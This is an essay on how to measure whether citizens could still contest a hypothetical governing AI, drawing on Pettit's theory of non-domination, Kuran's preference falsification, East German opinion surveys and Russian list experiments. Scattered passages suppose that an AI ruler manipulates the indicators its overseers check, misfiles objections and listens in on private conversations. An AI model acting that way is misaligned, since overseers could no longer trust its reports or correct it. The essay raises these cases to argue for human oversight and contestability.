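# How to tell whether people can still oppose a governing AI

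## What has to be measured, and why silence is poor evidence

A governing AI is an AI system that makes or directs binding decisions for a society, such as how much tax a household owes, who gets a hospital bed first, and where the police patrol. No AI holds that position today. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that AI systems already govern in a looser sense, because they rank speech, filter applicants and triage claims, but a firm or public agency is still responsible for each of them. If an AI did rule a society outright, people would want to know both whether it ruled well and whether they could still oppose it. Evidence that it ruled well would not show that they could oppose it. The available evidence is indirect and comes from states whose subjects hid their opinions, automated decisions that people tried to overturn, experiments on persuasion, and proposals for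 measuring power.

Suppose an AI has governed a country of 40 million adults for ten years. Incomes have risen and the hospitals work. The AI's annual report lists 1,200 formal objections and repeats a standing guarantee that any citizen may object, protest, leave or refuse to cooperate. The report shows that the guarantee exists and that few people used it, but not why so few did or what happened after the 1,200 objections.

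The guarantee is a formal permission, a rule about what people may do. Effective capacity is what they could do in practice, without suffering more than they can bear and with a real chance of changing the outcome. If the only complaints office opens one morning a week in the capital, a farmer at the other end of the country has permission to complain but little capacity to do so. People can also have capacity without permission, since an illegal strike sometimes gets a ministry to negotiate. The political philosopher Philip Pettit builds a similar distinction into his theory of freedom. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he argues that freedom has to be "effective or real, not merely formal", and that someone who lacks the capacity to take one of the options in a choice is not even a candidate for freedom in that choice.

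### Voice, exit and refusal

Two standard terms in the study of opposition, voice and exit, come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. Voice means objecting from within, as when a parent writes to the school board about a new timetable, and exit means leaving, as when she moves her child to another school. Leaving can also work as a signal, because a school that loses pupils has a reason to ask why. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a summary of Hirschman's argument, treats the loss of both options as a sign of oppression.

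Voice takes time and can invite reprisals. One person's complaint also seldom achieves much unless others join in, so the likely gain may not justify the hours spent. That alone would keep many people quiet even under a perfectly tolerant government. Exit from a shop or a school is easy by comparison, but exit from a country can mean giving up a home, a career and a language. If the same AI system governed the neighbouring countries too, leaving might achieve nothing.

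Refusal means withholding the cooperation that an arrangement needs, as when tax clerks stop processing returns. Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, made it central to his account of political power. *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* (Sharp, 2013) lists six sources of rulers' power: acceptance of their authority, the number of people who help them, the skills of those people, habits of obedience and shared belief, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on obedience. Even punishment needs people willing to carry it out, and a ruler who relies on detailed control needs more helpers. Sharp wrote about human rulers. A government that runs on machines might need far fewer clerks and guards, which is the worry behind what AI researchers call gradual disempowerment. Refusal could then lose its force even though it remained legal.

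### Why people stay silent

Suppose the governing AI cuts the housing allowance in one district and nobody there objects. At least six explanations fit.

| Explanation | What a resident would say in confidence | What might end the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Contentment | The cut was fair, or does not matter much | A worse policy |
| Fear | The cut was unfair, but objecting could cost me my job | Protection that people believe in |
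| Resignation | The cut was unfair, and objecting is a waste of time | An objection that visibly changed something |
| Ignorance of the remedy | The cut was unfair, and I did not know I could appeal | Clear notice of the decision and of the appeal |
| Lack of means | The cut was unfair, but I cannot spare the days or pay a lawyer | A cheap and quick procedure |
| Preferences that the ruler has shaped | The cut was fair | Hard to say; perhaps other sources of information |

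A district will usually contain several of these at once, and a measure that addresses one may do nothing for another. For example, a promise of immunity won't help someone who thinks nobody reads the objections. Frightened people may even applaud. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private preference because of expected rewards or punishments.

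The main difficulty with the table is that people in its top and bottom rows give the same answer. A confidential interview can distinguish contented people from frightened ones, but not from people whose contentment the ruler produced, say by choosing which arguments they ever heard, because they too honestly report being content. Pettit uses an objection from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to explain why the difference matters. If freedom meant only that nothing blocks what a person wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. The locked door therefore has to count as a limit on his freedom even if he never tries to open it.

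### How much the silence is worth

Some arithmetic shows how little the visitor can take from the annual report. Suppose she is undecided between two accounts of the country: people are broadly content (C), or they are unhappy and afraid (F). She gives each a probability of one half. Write S for the observation that few people object. Suppose a contented population would produce S with probability 0.95 and a frightened one with probability 0.90. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation once a piece of evidence has come in, then yields

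$$P(C \mid S) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.475}{0.925} \approx 0.51$$

Her estimate has moved from 50% to 51%. The size of the change depends on the ratio between 0.95 and 0.90, however striking the quiet may look. Ten quiet years in a row would raise her estimate to about 63% if each year were independent evidence. But a population too frightened to object in one year will usually be too frightened in the next, so her estimate should stay well below 63%.

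If objecting took little effort and was safe, everybody knew how to do it, and past objections had visibly worked, an unhappy population would stay this quiet with a probability of only 0.10. With the other numbers unchanged, the same 1,200 objections would then raise her estimate from 50% to 90%. Silence can also be evidence against contentment, because contented people still complain about potholes and late trains. If they would be this quiet with probability 0.70, and frightened people with probability 0.90, her estimate would fall from 50% to 44%.

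These probabilities are illustrative. The one that matters most is the chance that the country would be this quiet if people were unhappy, and she cannot work that out from the complaint count. Before she can treat the silence as evidence, she has to measure effective capacity separately, by finding out how difficult or risky it is to object, who knows about the procedure and what happened to those who tried it. The count also comes from the ruler itself. A system that can lose objections, or file them as enquiries, can produce a low figure whatever people feel.

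### A kind ruler whom nobody can contest

Suppose the visitor somehow establishes that nearly everyone is content and that nobody manipulated them into feeling that way. On Pettit's view, she still does not know whether they are free.

Pettit's account starts from interference, which one agent commits by removing an option from another's choice, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates you if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody holds such uncontrolled power over you. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire staff for speaking out about politics but lets them say what they like at election time. The staff can speak because the employer allows it. The guarantee in the annual report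 may be the same kind of permission.

Pettit takes the idea from Roman writers, who thought the same of a slave with a kindly master. Berlin had compared a free choice to a set of open doors, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them. Princeton Alumni Weekly's profile of Pettit, *Faculty Book*, reports his example of the American colonies, which objected to the British crown's power to tax them without consent even though the crown did not always use it.

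Two tests let a person apply this idea. The eyeball test concerns relations between citizens. People pass it if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to feel fear or deference because of somebody's power to interfere with them. The test depends on whether they have good reason for these feelings, not on whether they have the feelings, so a timid person with solid legal protection passes and a defiant person with none fails. Pettit adds that people can live under domination and learn of it only afterwards, so an honest report of feeling free does not prove freedom.

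The tough-luck test concerns the state. Pettit asks whether people who lose out from a law have reason to put the result down to bad luck, or whether they must suspect a will that is hostile or indifferent to their interests. For example, a village may end up beside a new runway. If the villagers could see the evidence, argue at an inquiry, go to court and vote against the ministers responsible, on the same terms as every other village, they can regret the result without having been wronged. If an AI chose the site and nothing the villagers did could have changed the choice, they have only its word that it weighed their interests. That arrangement fails the test even if the site is the right one.

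Pettit thinks that to pass it, people need an equal share in three kinds of control over those who decide. Disciplinary control consists of limits such as the rule of law and entrenched rights. Selectional control covers how officials get their posts. Contestatory control is the power to challenge what officials do, and it requires both information about the government's performance and avenues of challenge "in the courts, the media and the streets". Contesting a decision, in this sense, means challenging it in a way that can lead to a review, a change or a reversal.

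Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the argument to a superintelligent governor, a system far more capable than any human institution across most of what governments do. Rost argues that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate citizens who lacked effective contestatory control. A right of appeal would not supply that control by itself, because both the person who challenges a decision as arbitrary and the body that hears the appeal must be able to tell whether it is arbitrary. Rost assumes a very wide gap in ability. The argument is much weaker for an AI no more capable than a competent ministry, because a court with good experts could still follow its decisions.

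Niko Kolodny, whose view Pettit describes and disputes, thinks that subordination, which means standing below another person in a hierarchy, is a deeper concern than unused power. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, a powerful party can end subordination by declining to use or endorse its power. Kolodny also holds that only natural persons can stand above others in this way, which seems to imply that an AI could not subordinate anyone, though the people who owned or instructed it could. He doubts that any state could meet Pettit's standard.

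Pettit replies with Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well-meaning. Pettit also distinguishes between limits that a constitution forces on officials and ideals that officials choose to follow. Whatever the merits of the larger dispute, anyone trying to check on a governing AI has a practical reason to side with him. Outsiders would find the AI's goodwill very hard to verify and would have to verify it again after every update, but they can observe whether a court can halt one of its decisions.

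### Judging a ruler by results

Many people will find these concerns too fussy. They may say that if the system halves child mortality and ends homelessness, losing the right to protest against it matters little. This reply rests on what philosophers call instrumentalism, the view that institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes. Rost considers it the best case for AI government and does not dismiss it.

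But judging a ruler by results requires a standard that the ruler didn't set and a way to notice when the ruler falls short of it. Legislators can judge a central bank this way because, with a few economists on their staff, they can see whether inflation is near the target. A far more capable system could predict which indicators its overseers would check and influence those indicators. For example, hospital waiting times fall if hospitals treat people faster, but also if the system changes who counts as waiting. Rost adds that only the system may have the abilities needed to tell whether an indicator still tracks what people care about.

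Dissent partly resolves Rost's difficulty. The tenant who lost her allowance knows that the system has her income wrong, even if she doesn't understand the model that made the mistake. Forty such complaints from one district suggest a faulty rule. The system may lack this information and its own indicators may hide it, so even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to make objecting easy and safe, and to treat an unexplained lack of objections as a fault in the monitoring. But people also object to correct decisions, so somebody has to review the objections. And Rost's difficulty remains for slow or thinly spread harms, which no one person may ever notice.

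Abiri objects to the appeal to results for a different reason. Social media platforms gave people far more room to speak and organise, yet the public still disputed the right of a few firms to set the rules. On this view, good performance does not amount to authorization. Abiri's remedy includes a principle of contestation, which requires a challenge that people can actually bring, impartial review, and effective redress that fixes "both outcomes and rules". That phrase distinguishes relief for one person from a change of course, meaning a change to the general policy. However, Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among the governed that power is rightful. Fear can make people profess that belief without holding it, and a persuasive ruler can lead them to hold it. A high score for legitimacy in this sense would therefore leave the visitor about as unsure as the 1,200 objections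 did.

### Four questions to put to the guarantee

To find out whether the guarantee in the annual report is true, the visitor needs answers to four questions.

1. What do people privately think? She needs a method that lets frightened people answer truthfully, and even that will not tell her where their opinions came from.

2. Which opposition does the ruler permit? Published rules are a poor guide if officials or automated filters apply them unevenly. One way to find out is a probe: a deliberate act of opposition, or a request, that somebody makes in order to see how those in power respond.

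3. Does a challenge change anything? An office that answers every letter politely and alters nothing offers voice in form only. It also matters what changes, because a ruler can pay off each person who complains and leave the policy in place for everyone who does not.

4. Could people force a change if the ruler refused? A ruler might enjoy sincere support, tolerate every protest and revise its policies whenever somebody makes a good argument, and all of it might last only as long as the ruler wished. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how much difficulty or danger an agent would face if it interfered. So the visitor has to ask what it would cost the system to ignore a challenge, and who could impose that cost.

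## East Germany: public assent and hidden opposition

On 7 May 1989 East Germany held local elections. Voters received one list of candidates, controlled by the ruling communist party, the Socialist Unity Party (SED), and most folded the ballot and put it in the box without entering the booth. The government announced that 98.85% had approved the list. By October tens of thousands of people were marching through Leipzig on Monday evenings. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and in the free election of 18 March 1990 the SED's successor party won about 16% of the vote.

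Even the people who brought the government down had not expected to. Early in 1990 the Allensbach Institute, a West German pollster, asked East Germans whether they had foreseen such a revolution a year before. About three quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise (Kuran 1991, *Now out of Never*). The true share was probably higher, because people tend to overestimate what they foresaw once they know how events turned out.

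### Why a hated government can look popular

Kuran had published his explanation in *Sparks and prairie fires* in April 1989, a month before the local elections. He asked why nobody foresaw earlier revolutions, namely the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the fall of the Shah of Iran in January 1979. Sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

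In Kuran's model a government and an opposition compete, and their programmes sit at the two ends of a scale from 0 (the government's) to 1 (the opposition's). Everyone outside the two leaderships has a private preference $x$ somewhere on that scale, which is the position she would take in a secret ballot. She also has a public preference $y$, the position she shows to other people. To keep things simple, Kuran assumes that she always ends up siding openly with one camp or the other, so that $y$ is either 0 or 1. She picks whichever gives her the higher total of

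$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

The first term, $R(y)$, is reputational utility, which is what she gains or loses because of how others treat someone with that public position. It covers promotions, friendships and visits from the police, and it grows with the share of people who take the same side. The second, $N(y \mid x)$, is the utility of integrity, which is highest when she says what she thinks and falls as the gap between $x$ and $y$ widens. Kuran leaves out the benefit of living under a better government because one person's stance hardly affects which government the country gets, and she will enjoy or suffer the result whatever she says.

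Her choice therefore depends on $S^e$, the share of the population that she expects to side with the opposition:

$$V(0 \mid x) = f(1 - S^e) + N(1 - x)$$

$$V(1 \mid x) = F(S^e) + N(x)$$

Here $f$ and $F$ are the reputational rewards of supporting the government and the opposition, and each rises with the size of its camp. As a made-up example, let each reward equal the camp's share of the population, and let integrity be worth 1 minus the gap between $x$ and $y$. A nurse with $x = 0.8$ dislikes the government a good deal. If she expects 5% of people to oppose it, supporting it gives her 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15 and opposing it gives her 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85, so she applauds. If she expects 30%, the totals are 0.90 and 1.10, so she protests. Her opinion of the government is the same in both cases. She switches to protest once she expects more than 20% of people to oppose the government, and a colleague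 who liked the government better would switch at a higher percentage.

The size of the opposition people expect thus determines its actual size, and the opposition stops changing when the two are equal. This can happen at more than one level. In one of Kuran's examples, a country with no open opposition will stay that way if people expect it to. But if something persuades them that more than 20% oppose the government, opposition becomes unanimous, even though no one's private opinions have changed. In another example, a fifth of the population privately holds the most hostile view possible and still nobody speaks up. Kuran also gives people different weights, since a lieutenant in the capital matters more to a government than a peasant in a remote village.

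Kuran uses the term "revolutionary potential" for how close a country is to such a collapse. It is the size of the swing that a revolution would bring, minus the jump in expected opposition needed to start it, each as a fraction of the largest possible swing. He describes two imaginary countries where an observer would count no protesters. One would swing by 0.8 but needs a jump of 0.5, so its potential is 0.3. The other would swing by 1 and needs a jump of only 0.2, so its potential is 0.8.

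### Ten people and one changed threshold

*Now out of Never* reduces the argument to a country of ten people. Each has a threshold, the percentage of the population that must already be in open opposition before that person joins. Kuran shares this idea with the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who used thresholds to model crowds (Granovetter 1978). In the first row of the table, one person protests whatever others do. She makes up 10% of the population, but everyone else's threshold is higher than that, so she remains alone.

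| | Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Open opponents in the end | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 | 47 |
| The second person's threshold falls | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 | 46 |
| The same fall, but the third person is more cautious | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 | 47 |

Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter with an official, and her threshold drops from 20% to 10%, so one protester is now enough for her to join. That raises the opposition to 20%, which brings in the third person, whose arrival brings in the fourth, and so on until only the government's most devoted supporter is left. In the bottom row, the third person's threshold is also changed, to 30%, so the movement stops at two people and the police can easily deal with it.

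An accurate survey of private opinion would not tell these three countries apart, because their average thresholds differ by a single point. The outcome depends on whether there is a gap near the bottom of the list of thresholds. The ten people cannot see the list either, so the participants can be as surprised as the police.

### What the authorities could count

The GDR had plenty of information about its citizens, and its election results were the least useful part. Citizens had the right to watch the count, and in the elections of May 1989 church and opposition groups sent observers to polling stations in Berlin and other cities. In several Berlin districts they recorded more No votes than the official total for the whole district, even though they had not covered every station, which proved fraud. But even by the observers' figures the official list won a large majority, because most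 people still voted for it while officials in the room watched. An honest count would have given a more accurate figure for the preferences people expressed in public, but it would not have revealed their private ones.

Petitions gave a different kind of evidence. East Germans wrote to the authorities in large numbers about flats, repairs and travel permits. In *Auf der Suche nach der schweigenden Mehrheit Ost* ("In search of the silent majority in the East"), the historian Jens Gieseke (2015) points out that petitioners had to express personal wishes in terms that the system accepted. This limited the subjects they raised and encouraged a sometimes artful rhetoric. A letter about a leaking roof is good evidence that the roof leaked, but its loyal opening paragraph is poor evidence that the writer supported the government.

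The Ministry for State Security, the secret police known as the Stasi, also wrote secret reports on the public mood for the party leadership. Its officers worked within the state's taboos, and the law treated some of the opinions they reported as crimes. Yet Gieseke finds that the Stasi and the GDR's own pollsters recorded the change in mood before 1989 considerably more accurately than Western researchers did. In those last years, people began to criticise the government more often and more sharply in half-public settings, such as meetings at work, readings by writers and talks with party secretaries. The leadership could have known that something was changing, and a good part of its surprise came from its failure to act on the reports.

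By the middle of 1989, more than 100,000 East Germans had applications for permanent emigration pending. Applicants risked their jobs and could expect harassment, so nobody applied to please the authorities. This makes the number of applications the one official series that preference falsification could only lower. However, people applied to join relatives or earn more as well as to escape the SED, and the figures left out the many who disliked the government but wanted to stay. The figures were also secret, so discontented East Germans could not use them to learn how many others felt the same way.

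### Asking the visitor about Person X

Outsiders had less access. From 1968 to 1989 the Munich polling institute Infratest ran an annual survey of East German opinion for the West German ministry in charge of relations with the GDR. Infratest saw no way to question East Germans directly, which would also have ruled out a list experiment, a later technique that hides each person's answer. It instead questioned West Germans who had visited the GDR. Each visitor chose one East German they had talked with at length, called "Person X" in the questionnaire, and reported what X thought about a series of topics. The published percentages for each topic exclude visitors who had not discussed it with X.

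The survey relied on conversations that East Germans would have had anyway with visitors from the West. An East German had less to fear from talking to a visiting cousin than to an unknown interviewer, and the cousin answered the survey questions after returning to the West. Some visitors at first suspected that the Stasi was behind the survey and worried about their hosts. The West German ministry received a few copies of each report, and none of the reports was published at the time.

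Gieseke, who studied the whole series, describes several biases:

- East Germans without Western contacts could not become Person X. The state forbade such contacts to many officials, so the survey found too few loyal supporters.
- Visitors could project their own views onto X. In 1984, 82% of them said that they wished for German reunification, and they ascribed the same wish to 87% of their Xs.
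- X might have agreed with the guest out of politeness, or defended the GDR out of reflex. This is preference falsification again, for a different audience.
- Western newspapers and experts described the GDR as stable, which made visitors less alert to change.

The visitors cannot have been simply projecting their own views onto the East Germans they described. Among people who wanted reunification, 25% of the visitors preferred a neutral Germany on the Austrian model, but visitors thought 35% of the East Germans would. They also thought GDR citizens saw real advantages in their country. Gieseke reads the figures as trends and warns against treating small changes from year to year as exact.

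| What visitors reported, in % | An early year | A middle year | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: one must be very careful in what one does or says | 76 (1968) | 67 (1978) | 66 | not available |
| X: living conditions in the GDR are bad | 14 (1968) | 35 (1983) | 27 | 37 |
| X: living conditions are better in West Germany | 79 (1975) | 87 (1980) | 85 | 89 |
| X: jobs are more secure in the GDR | 38 (1971) | 83 (1985) | 82 | 72 |
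| X: incomes are more fairly distributed in West Germany | 68 (1973) | 58 (1980) | 47 | 67 |
| Visitor: East Germans have become less satisfied with politics | 27 (1978) | 45 (1980) | 35 | 51 in May, 71 in August |

The top row matters most for interpreting the election results. If about two thirds of people think they must watch what they say, one would expect a 98.85% vote for the government whether or not they liked it. The survey also gave a fair idea of how much sincere support there was. Gieseke estimates that 10 to 30% of the population had accepted the SED's values as a whole, depending on the criterion, and the 16% vote of March 1990 falls inside that range. The comparison is rough, since voting for a party in a new situation is not the same as accepting an old system.

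But determined opponents were also a minority. Most people fell in between, and Gieseke describes them as pragmatic, concerned with their families' prospects and open to whatever either system could offer. In surveys between 1992 and 1994, after the GDR had ended, 72 to 81% of East Germans agreed that socialism was a good idea that had been badly carried out. Kuran's single scale from 0 to 1 cannot represent someone who wants the SED out of power but wants to keep the job guarantee.

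The survey gave no early warning. Attitudes to the political system looked roughly stable from about 1974 to 1988, and changed clearly only in the interviews of May and August 1989. In 1987 Infratest concluded that more than half the population had long since adapted to political conditions and saw no reason to show opposition. This described people's behaviour accurately, but Infratest treated their quiet as more stable than it was. People who have adapted will stay quiet only as long as they expect others to.

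Discontent had also been as high before without consequences. In 1983, 35% of Xs called living conditions bad, a larger share than in 1988, and visitors reported falling political satisfaction more often in 1980 than in 1988. A reader of the 1988 report could reasonably have decided that the worst was over.

Another reason the surveys missed the change that the Stasi recorded is that the surveys covered only private conversations. East Germans had been complaining to their Western relatives for years, and in the late 1980s they started complaining to their bosses as well. In the model's terms, Infratest approximately measured $x$ and the Stasi measured $y$, but neither measured $S^e$, the number of fellow citizens that people expected to join them.

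### How leaving came to help protest

Hirschman's 1970 book treated exit mainly as a rival to voice. A person who can leave has less reason to complain. "Why raise your voice in contradiction and get yourself into trouble", Hirschman asked, if you can always leave? Those who leave first are also often those who would have complained most effectively.

For most of its history the GDR fitted this view. Until the Wall went up in 1961, discontented people could take a train to West Berlin. Afterwards the state used exit to reduce opposition, expelling troublesome critics to the West and letting the West German government pay for prisoners' release. Polish dissidents had no equivalent of West Germany to go to, which may help explain why protest was much livelier in Poland.

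In 1989 emigration and protest grew together. Hungary began to take down the fence on its border with Austria in May and let East Germans cross freely from September, while thousands more camped in the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague. Hirschman (1993) revisited his theory and found that private emigration and public protest had combined to bring the regime down, although earlier experience had shown them mostly as alternatives. An increase in one did not necessarily reduce the other.

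Kuran's model helps to explain this. Neighbours learn little from one family's departure. When thousands leave within weeks and television shows them climbing embassy fences, everyone learns how many others are unhappy, and $S^e$ rises. East Germans saw these pictures on Western television, which 75% of visitors' Xs watched often or regularly, according to the visitors' reports in 1988. The departures also gave people who wished to stay a reason to act, because their workplaces and hospitals were losing staff. In Leipzig, some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to leave. Others answered that they were staying, which, coming from critics of the government, amounted to a demand that it change.

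The effect of emigration on protest depended on timing and numbers. In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff (2006) theorises that emigration can set off protest by revealing discontent, but can also weaken it by removing the friends and colleagues with whom people would have marched. Until the summer of 1989, the organised opposition, the would-be emigrants and the wider public had mostly acted separately, and sometimes in open conflict. A rise in departures is therefore hard to interpret by itself, since it may mean either that a country is losing its critics or that they are about to find one another.

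### Does the theory predict anything?

Anyone can fit thresholds to a revolution after it has happened. If a country has an uprising, its thresholds must have been close together, and if it stays quiet, there must have been a gap between them. Since nobody observes the thresholds beforehand, no outcome seems able to count against the theory.

Kuran replies that his theory predicts the surprise. *Now out of Never* states that revolutions will inevitably keep catching the world unprepared, and Kuran (1995) repeats the claim in its title, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*. A run of well-timed public forecasts would count against it. But continued surprise would support his theory less than it seems to, because other theories imply surprise too. If revolutions depended on accidents, or on whether a few men in a politburo lost their nerve, they would be just as hard to foresee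 even if nobody had hidden their preferences.

If Kuran's model is right, discontent alone should not be enough to produce revolt. He cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. The GDR in the early 1980s likewise had discontent without revolt. A government should also be in most danger when it loosens its controls, as the Shah did when he gave the press more freedom, because people then hear how many others share their complaints. But Kuran chose his cases because they had revolutions. A proper test would include governments that loosened their controls and survived.

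Kuran hoped in 1989 that pollsters might one day track revolutionary potential directly, but he recognized that announcing a high potential could start the revolution or lead the government to prevent it. Measuring opposition after a revolution is also difficult, because people who joined late have reason to claim that they were always opposed. Gieseke has similar doubts about interviews with former GDR citizens, because the hardships of unification coloured their memories and the interviews seldom include the millions who moved west.

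Critics have raised other objections to the theory. Kopstein, in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, argues that rational-choice accounts of 1989 treat popular dissatisfaction as insufficient for rebellion and so have to rely on intellectuals to mobilise everyone else. He focuses on the workers, to whom such accounts give little attention. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) traces talk of "Twitter revolutions" during the Arab Spring back to Granovetter and Kuran, among others, and complains that important things were lost in the process. It says cascade theories appeal to people partly because thresholds are so easy to simulate on a computer.

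Using a later mathematical model, Correa, Nandong and Shadmehr show that, where very large shocks are not too rare, one large, sudden rise in grievances brings people out to protest far more effectively than a series of small rises that leaves society with the same grievances. Even a complete record of private opinion on a given day would therefore not be enough to forecast protest, because it also matters how people came to hold those opinions.

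The most serious gap in Kuran's model is that it does not explain why the rulers held back in 1989. Soviet tanks had stopped East German street protests in June 1953, but in 1989 the Soviet Union did not intervene and the security forces in Leipzig did not shoot. Kuran can represent this restraint as a fall in the reward for backing the government, which lowers everyone's threshold. Private opinion also changed during the crisis. The share of Xs who thought incomes were more fairly distributed in West Germany rose from 47% to 67% in a single year, so part of what looked like long-hidden opposition may have been new.

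These objections weaken the theory's account of when governments fall much more than its account of how public assent can hide private opposition, because the GDR recorded a 98.85% vote and, within a year, held a secret ballot that can be compared with it.

### Person X under a governing AI

The Infratest method depended on private conversations and on interviews outside the state's control. East Germans could talk at home without the state overhearing most of it, and their visitors then returned to West Germany, where an institute independent of the SED interviewed them. A governing AI might run people's telephones and household devices, and people who assume it is listening will be as careful with a visiting cousin as with an official. It might also govern the cousin's country or process the institute's interviews. The survey could then continue every year with the same questions and a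 respectable sample, but measure only what people were willing to say when they thought the AI would hear it.

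## Surveys in Russia and China: asking without exposing the respondent

Pollsters in Russia and China can interview citizens directly, whereas Infratest had to ask other people about East Germans. Most respondents in both countries say they support the government. In January 2015, 86% of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent polling agency, that they supported Vladimir Putin's activities as president. In a 2018 Chinese survey, 90% said they trusted the central government. A list experiment estimates how many people sincerely hold such a view, without revealing what any particular person thinks.

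### How the list experiment works

Suppose a researcher randomly divides 2,000 adults into two equal groups. The first group sees three statements: "I drink tea most mornings", "I follow football" and "I would like to live by the sea". The second group sees the same three and a fourth, "I approve of the government". Each person says how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.

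Suppose the first group's average is 1.30 and the second group's is 1.85. The researcher assigned the lists at random, so the two groups should be about equally fond of tea, football and the sea, and the difference of 0.55 should come from the fourth statement. The researcher therefore estimates that 55% of people approve of the government. If 80% had said so when asked directly, the gap of 25 points would suggest that about a quarter of the population was hiding its opinion. The researcher still can't tell whether a particular person who answered "two" approves of the government.

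This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth because of the luck of the draw. For a direct question that all 2,000 people answer honestly, it is

$$SE_{\text{direct}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{2000}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points. For the list, the researcher also needs the variance of the counts, which describes how much they differ from person to person. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed three decades of list experiments and found an average variance of 0.75 for the shorter list. The extra statement adds 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25, if people's opinion of the government has nothing to do with tea or football. The standard error of the difference is then

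$$SE_{\text{list}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75}{1000} + \frac{1.00}{1000}} \approx 0.042$$

or 4.2 points. With 95% confidence, the direct question would put approval between 53% and 57%, and the list would put it between 47% and 63%. The researcher could not even say whether most people approve.

The list is less precise because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and differences over tea and football add noise to that half's answers. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With 2,000 respondents, the list tends to come closer to the truth only when misreporting throws the direct question off by more than about 4 percentage points. Proving that people misreport is harder. With 1,000 respondents, misreporting has to exceed 16 percentage points before the researcher has an 80% chance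 of detecting it. Of the 264 list experiments in the review, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have given a better estimate.

### Putin's popularity in 2015

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real*, checked Putin's ratings with lists in January and March 2015. Levada interviewed a nationally representative sample of about 1,600 people each time. One list named Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, leaders of opposition parties that the Kremlin tolerated. In January, people who saw only those three names supported 1.11 of them on average, while people who also saw Putin's name supported 1.92. The difference puts his support at 81%, compared with 86% when people were asked directly. A second list, which used Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin instead, gave 79%. The team concluded that about 80% of Russians supported Putin and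 that most of them meant it.

But a list does not protect everyone. If a man supports none of the four politicians, answering "none" tells the interviewer that he does not support Putin. If he is nervous, he may say "one" instead. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real*, their first report on these surveys, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015) calculated how much this "floor effect" could matter. In January, 33% of the people with Putin on the historical list said "one", as did 37% on the contemporary list. If all of them really supported nobody, Putin's support would fall to 47% or 44%. That would require nobody in the sample to support Putin and none of the others, which the team found implausible.

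Researchers can make "none" and "all" rare by choosing items that appeal to different people. LSE's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022) describes a list with four items: cash transfers to poor families, same-sex marriage, state measures to prevent abortion, and the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine. Few people will support both same-sex marriage and curbs on abortion, so few will answer "four". According to the article, no one will ever know a given respondent's view of the war. This is slightly overstated, because an answer of "none" or "four" reveals it. Among about 3,000 Russians who took this survey online, measured support for the war was 71% with a direct question and 61% with the list.

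### Why the pollsters asked about Fidel Castro

Frye's team repeated the Putin lists in 2020 and 2021, and again in June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The gap between the direct answers and the list estimates had become much wider. In March 2021, 63% of respondents said they supported Putin when asked directly, but the estimates from two lists were 40% and 44%. By then the security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the authorities had arrested him on his return to Russia, and police had detained many of the people who protested. The wider gap does not by itself show that a fifth of Russians had learned to hide their opposition.

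Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real* that this would probably have been a mistake. They had also run placebo lists, in which the extra name is someone Russians can criticise safely, such as Fidel Castro. If a placebo list also gives a lower figure than the direct question, fear is unlikely to be the reason.

| Person and date | Direct question, % | List, % | Gap in points |
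|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63 | 40 and 44 | 23 and 19 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56 | 34 | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84 | 63 | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54 | 40 | 14 |

Russians had little reason to fear admitting that they disliked Castro, a former president of Cuba, so something else was probably lowering the list figures. Frye and colleagues attribute it to artificial deflation, in which people undercount more as the list gets longer. Respondents may lose patience with a longer list, or Putin's name may make the other politicians look worse by comparison, so that respondents leave out someone they would have counted on the shorter list. In 2022 the team replaced the other politicians with everyday statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", and the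 gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

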